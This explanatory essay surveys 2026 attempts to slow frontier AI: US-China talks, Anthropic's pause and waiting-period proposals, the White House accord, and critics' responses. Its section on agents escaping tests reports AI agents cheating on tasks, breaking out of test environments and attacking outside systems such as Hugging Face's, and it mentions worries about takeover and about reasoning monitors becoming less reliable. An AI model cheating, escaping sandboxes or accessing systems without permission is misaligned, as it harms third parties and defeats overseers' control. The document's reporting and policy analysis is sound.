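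At a Washington summit in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also reports that President Trump had been reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

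Trump and President Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government had explained how this would work by late November (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert.

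These steps could prevent an accident from turning into a crisis, and officials who already know one another may find it easier to negotiate limits later. But a government that secretly restarts its research is unlikely to disclose it. A joint pause would need inspectors, an inventory of chips and a plan for responding to violations, and neither government has announced any of these.

The United States is also trying to preserve its lead. In the week of the Shenzhen summit, it further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. In Gan's model, slowing the follower's own research by a quarter lengthens its catch-up time from 12 to 13.5 months. Halving the rate at which the follower learns from the leader lengthens the catch-up time to 14.9 months. Either change would give the leader more time to respond to cheating.

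But a larger lead may make an agreement less attractive to the follower. Gan's main example assumes that each country would have half the strategic control after a race. If the leader could expect 55 percent instead, the follower would gain less from an agreement and have more reason to cheat, so cooperation could hold only until month 10.8. Chip controls could therefore give the United States more time to pause alone while making a joint pause harder to sustain.

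## Attempts to slow AI development in 2026

By December 2026 the United States and China had not agreed to any limit on AI development, so the year's attempts to slow it came mostly from American companies and their employees. These attempts are a rough test of the racing models, which predict that competing developers will go faster than they would if they chose a pace together, and that one company's restraint will achieve little.

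### A dropped commitment and a joint request

Anthropic's 2023 safety policy committed the company to pause training if its precautions fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026, less than three years later, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The decision fits models of competition between AI companies, in which a company that pauses alone loses ground to its rivals. But a promise to pause is useful only if the company keeps it under that competitive pressure.

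In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support international work on the technology and rules needed to slow automated AI development deliberately, but did not ask any company to slow down. They warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control them. Each company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone.

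People can agree that the option to slow down would be useful even if they disagree about whether to do it now. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and a co-founder of Google DeepMind. Among those who added comments, Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, thought pacing would work only if countries did it together, and that doing it badly could make things worse. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wanted laboratories to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved.

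### Agents that got out of their tests

By September, three companies had disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments. In the most serious case, OpenAI agents trying to cheat on their assigned tasks attacked systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Nobody was hurt, and the financial damage was small. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models had entered other organisations' systems without permission, and that Meta also disclosed an incident.

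Outside investigators published a detailed account of the worst of these near misses so other developers could learn from it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the models began hacking outside systems.

### Two essays in September

On 6 September, OpenAI's chief scientist called for stronger safeguards and international coordination in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki warned that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Calls Its AI 'An Alien Mind'* (The AI Downside, 2026) reports that Pachocki also conceded that one of OpenAI's main safety tools, reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, was becoming less reliable. *An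 OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced on the same day that its agents were doing 3.1 days of work for every day of human work.

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) the following weekend, giving two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the Hugging Face incident. He thought an equally misaligned but more capable group of agents could do catastrophic damage, and he feared that such a group might be able to take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

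Amodei had seen little point in the pause proposed in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He compared studying them to learning about human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Current models can deceive and cheat, so researchers can study these faults directly. He thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time for alignment.

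His plan had three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators roughly the access that its employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Amodei noted that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking the difficulty of verification seriously.

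Martin, a former US Treasury official, writes in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with Amodei within a day. Martin describes a kind of prisoner's dilemma in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without assurance that the other won't take advantage. Both companies were preparing to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars. AI stocks fell that week.

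The agreement is weak evidence that the companies would slow down. A developer has reason to call for a joint promise whether it would keep the promise or hopes to carry on while its rivals slow down. Action that goes against a company's own interests is better evidence. OpenAI's Sam Altman said safety concerns would delay the company's sale of shares, though Basu reports OpenAI was also seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. Anthropic went ahead with its own sale in November.

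### The White House Accord

On 29 September, President Trump and executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino describes four layers of control that companies should set up for their most advanced models:

- Controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and prevent it from breaking into other systems.
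- An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks them again.
- An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

The accord sets no limit on pace and creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

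An agreement on pace would need something like the third layer, because each company would want an outsider to confirm that its rivals were keeping their word. But the accord gives an auditor no power to stop a company that ignores a warning. The signatories also showed little sign of slowing down that day. OpenAI announced products designed to make AI more persistent and independent, and Trump promised not to "stifle" the technology.

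### What Anthropic proposed and what it did

On 30 November, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which calls a full stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and developers can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that developers could not build AI safely.

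The essay outlines a possible American law with five elements:

- Companies assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or using one internally.
- Government agencies or licensed organisations test the models.
- Outside evaluators work inside every frontier company.
- A waiting period limits the use of new models in AI research.
- The government paces the frontier more generally. Amodei favours blocking models that pass certain levels of capability unless safety and security have improved to match.

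The proposed waiting period would be 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could make it much longer. During that time, a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve the abilities of future frontier models. Amodei wants to prevent fully autonomous recursive self-improvement while allowing routine uses, such as writing code to filter data.

Anthropic also took two steps on its own. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at improving AI capabilities. Amodei calls this an experiment. The company also delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Amodei said that the company would extend the delay if necessary and that no security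 incident had prompted it (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

Some readers of StanislavKrym's forum post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether the pause was real. One suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and planned to spend the time on later stages of training anyway. Another thought a false public claim would be too risky because an employee would expose it. A third pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety.

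### How much time the measures would buy

The AI Futures Project estimated how far each measure would push back later milestones. Lifland reports these median results, which are highly uncertain:

| Measure | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Anthropic's 14-day waiting period, kept up throughout takeoff | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

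The pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days, although Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

The estimates differ so much because a waiting period slows research again with every new model, while the pretraining delay happens once and lets other research continue. A simple calculation, much cruder than the AI Futures Project's model, gives similar results for the waiting periods. Suppose that the speed of research depends on the best model researchers may use. Under a waiting period of length w, they always use a model from w earlier, so research goes a little more slowly than it could. If w is short, the lost time adds up to roughly

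Delay ≈ w × ln(v₁/v₀)

Here v₀ is the speed of research when the rule begins, and v₁ is the speed it would have at the milestone without the rule. If better models don't speed up research at all, the two speeds are equal and the rule causes no delay. If research becomes 2.7 times as fast, the delay is about one waiting period, and if it becomes 7.4 times as fast, the delay is about two:

14 × ln 2.7 ≈ 14 days

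14 × ln 7.4 ≈ 28 days

These speeds are chosen to match the estimates for the 14-day period. At the same speeds, a period of 60 to 90 days would cause delays of two to three months and four to six months, slightly more than the AI Futures Project expects.

The calculation also shows why the delay doesn't simply grow with the number of models. Häggström assumes that it does in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). If six more generations of Claude lead to a loss of control, and all progress stops for 14 days after each one, the policy delays that loss by 6 × 14 = 84 days. In practice, people and older models would keep working during each wait, so Häggström's figure is probably too generous to Anthropic, as he intended.

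Even the estimates for the waiting periods may be too high. For the legal period, Lifland assumes the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, but Amodei's proposal covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities". A company might avoid the wait by making many small improvements, none significant by itself. Anthropic's 14-day rule also binds only Anthropic, so a rival could reach the same milestones on its old schedule.

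A six-week pause in pretraining delays progress so little because Anthropic can keep improving its methods and its existing models. The delayed training run can use what researchers learned in the meantime, so the new model may arrive later but be better. Amodei nevertheless calls the delay very substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both descriptions can be right, since Anthropic could lose customers if its model is late, even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost on schedule.

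The few days of lost progress also don't measure what the six-week pretraining delay is meant to achieve. The delay could matter far more than those days if better security stops a rival from stealing the next model, or better alignment prevents a serious fault. Nobody outside the company can yet tell how much security or alignment has improved.

The measures are small compared with the extra year or two that Amodei wanted in September. The legal waiting period, which Congress has not passed, would add at most about five months before AI could do nearly all white-collar work. The rule that Anthropic adopted alone would add about one month. Amodei's proposal to block models until safety catches up could add much more time, but only if a government used that power.

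Amodei thinks that a period of 60 to 90 days would be good policy for every company, but Anthropic has adopted one of only 14 days. The racing models predict this behavior from a company that takes the danger seriously but has to compete.

### How much slower, and who decides

Häggström compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He had first described Amodei's approach as slowing to 50, but after the November essay he thought 85 was closer. He wants Anthropic to stop, regardless of what its rivals do. Supporters call this approach SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". Häggström believes that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay or avoid doing so.

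One reader of StanislavKrym's post explained why somebody might reject it. Suppose things have an 80 percent chance of going well if Anthropic develops powerful AI quickly, and a 60 percent chance if somebody else does. Anthropic would make things worse by stopping if its rivals carried on.

But a dramatic stop might persuade them to slow down too. Suppose, for illustration, that this happens with probability q and raises the chance of a good outcome to 95 percent. Stopping is then better if

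0.95q + 0.6(1 − q) > 0.8, so q > 0.2/0.35 ≈ 57 percent

If Anthropic's rivals were just as careful, any chance of persuading them would be enough. The dispute therefore depends on how much safer Anthropic is than its competitors, and on how they and their governments would respond. Anthropic's employees are not well placed to judge impartially how much safer their company is.

The AI Futures Project would also go much further than Amodei, but it relies more on governments. Lifland wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the United States is serious about negotiating an international slowdown such as Plan A. In his essay, Amodei says little about international agreements. Lifland supports the proposed waiting period but wants it to be longer, and prefers limits on the compute that companies use for AI research. The main disagreement is over how long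 alignment research will take. A moderate slowdown by American companies might be enough if a year or two of research would make the remaining risk very small, but the AI Futures Project doubts that it would.

Lifland also doubts that anyone can measure risk well enough to make clear decisions about which models to block. Contested judgements seem unavoidable, but Lifland would rather leave them to the government than to companies judging their own products.

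In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz objects to Anthropic's wider strategy, which Amodei calls a "Race to the Top". Anthropic tries to show that careful practices are compatible with commercial success, so that other companies copy them to attract staff and customers. Amodei admits that this works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz answers that rivals will copy both the safety practices and the race to superintelligence, which he considers a bad trade if the practices are inadequate. He agrees with Amodei that a federal law should leave states free to pass stricter rules, and that obeying it should not protect companies from lawsuits over harm they cause.

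Dave Karpf raises a different objection in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but doesn't think AI companies should design their own regulation. He points out that the September proposals would all benefit Anthropic, which could revise them whenever they got in its way. His main example is the plan for outside evaluators, whom Amodei compared to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that the law requires bank supervisors and backs them with large fines. He also argues that evaluators who earn a fifth of what Anthropic's employees earn will eventually apply for jobs there, and that if they earn the same, the money will come from people who have invested heavily in the company. He compares the arrangement to the energy company Enron's relationship with its auditor, Arthur Andersen, before Enron collapsed.

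Anthropic's redactions in METR's October assessment lend this concern some support. The November essay partly answers Karpf by calling for mandatory tests and government power to block models. But until such a law exists, the company decides when to slow down and by how much.

OpenAI's official position is harder to classify. In *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published in September, the company listed its first goal as building an automated AI researcher, using it to work on alignment, and finding ways for people to remain part of self-improvement. It also called for shared international standards. On 30 November, the day of Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that it was "imperative to continue building smarter AI". They also wanted limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative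 to people.

A limit of that kind caps AI's capabilities but doesn't necessarily slow progress toward the cap. OpenAI's plan also begins with the automated researcher, which a waiting period would delay. Mowshowitz's *An Alien Mind* (2026), a commentary on Pachocki's essay, summarizes his position as saying that OpenAI will hold back further scaling when necessary but can't solve the problem alone. As with Anthropic, the difficult part is deciding when holding back has become necessary.

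### Pacing for the sake of speed, and opposition to it

Some people who want rapid progress also support pacing. In *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (2026), Venkatesh Rao writes that "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI", adapting a military saying that careful movements save time overall. For example, a few extra months of tests might have spared the makers of the Comet airliner the years of grounding that followed its crashes. Similarly, if a serious AI accident led governments to ban new models for years, even a developer that cared only about speed would have done better to accept a short delay. However, this argument supports only enough caution to avoid a public disaster, and a developer that expected a rival to cause the accident first might still choose not to delay.

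Some opponents of a slowdown are in countries that are trying to catch up. Huxiu's Chinese commentary *我们不能被硅谷“AI刹车论”吓住* (2026; roughly, "We can't let Silicon Valley's talk of AI brakes scare us") argues that a follower that slows down will never catch up. It describes international coordination, outside audits and compulsory standards as ways to write the leaders' present position into law. In Gan's model, a joint pause preserves the gap between the two countries, which supports part of this argument. Chinese officials could therefore believe the warnings about AI and still reject a deal that would keep their country behind.

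The commentary also criticises Pachocki's reasoning. It questions how researchers can trust an automated researcher to solve alignment if they can no longer reliably monitor how their models think. It adds that a company can't consistently argue both that it must be the fastest and that everyone should slow down, because it will act only on the first claim. The first objection is serious, and Bowkis and colleagues raised a similar concern about errors that human reviewers can't recognise. But it counts against building the automated researcher quickly, so it hardly supports China keeping up its pace. The commentary proposes that China develop safety as a technical strength instead of treating it as a brake.

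The main opposition in Washington came from the Trump administration, which wanted to preserve the American lead and preferred self-regulation to new rules. That position is compatible with the accord's safety controls, but it leaves companies with the same competitive reasons to hurry.

### What the public and researchers prefer

In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64 percent of US adults, including majorities of both parties, said that AI is developing too fast, and 8 percent said too slowly. This shows broad discontent with the pace, but people who say "too fast" may be thinking of jobs, privacy or electricity prices, and they may not support a particular limit once they hear its downsides.

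AI researchers were more divided when AI Impacts surveyed them in 2023. It asked what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, assuming any change in speed affected all projects equally. About 35 percent preferred slower progress, 27 percent the current speed, and 38 percent faster progress. Under that assumption, respondents didn't have to fear that slowing down would let a less careful rival take the lead. Many researchers may have changed their minds since then, as Amodei did, but the number can't be estimated from the July statement because it includes only people who chose to sign.

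Public opposition can also slow AI without any agreement on pace. The Huxiu commentary cites a Gallup survey in which seven in ten Americans opposed data centres in their area, and says such opposition has led developers to cancel several projects. Fewer data centres would mean less compute for each new generation of models, and little unused compute that could cause a jump later. But a compute shortage would also slow safety research, and it would give no one a reason to test a model for longer before using it to build the next.
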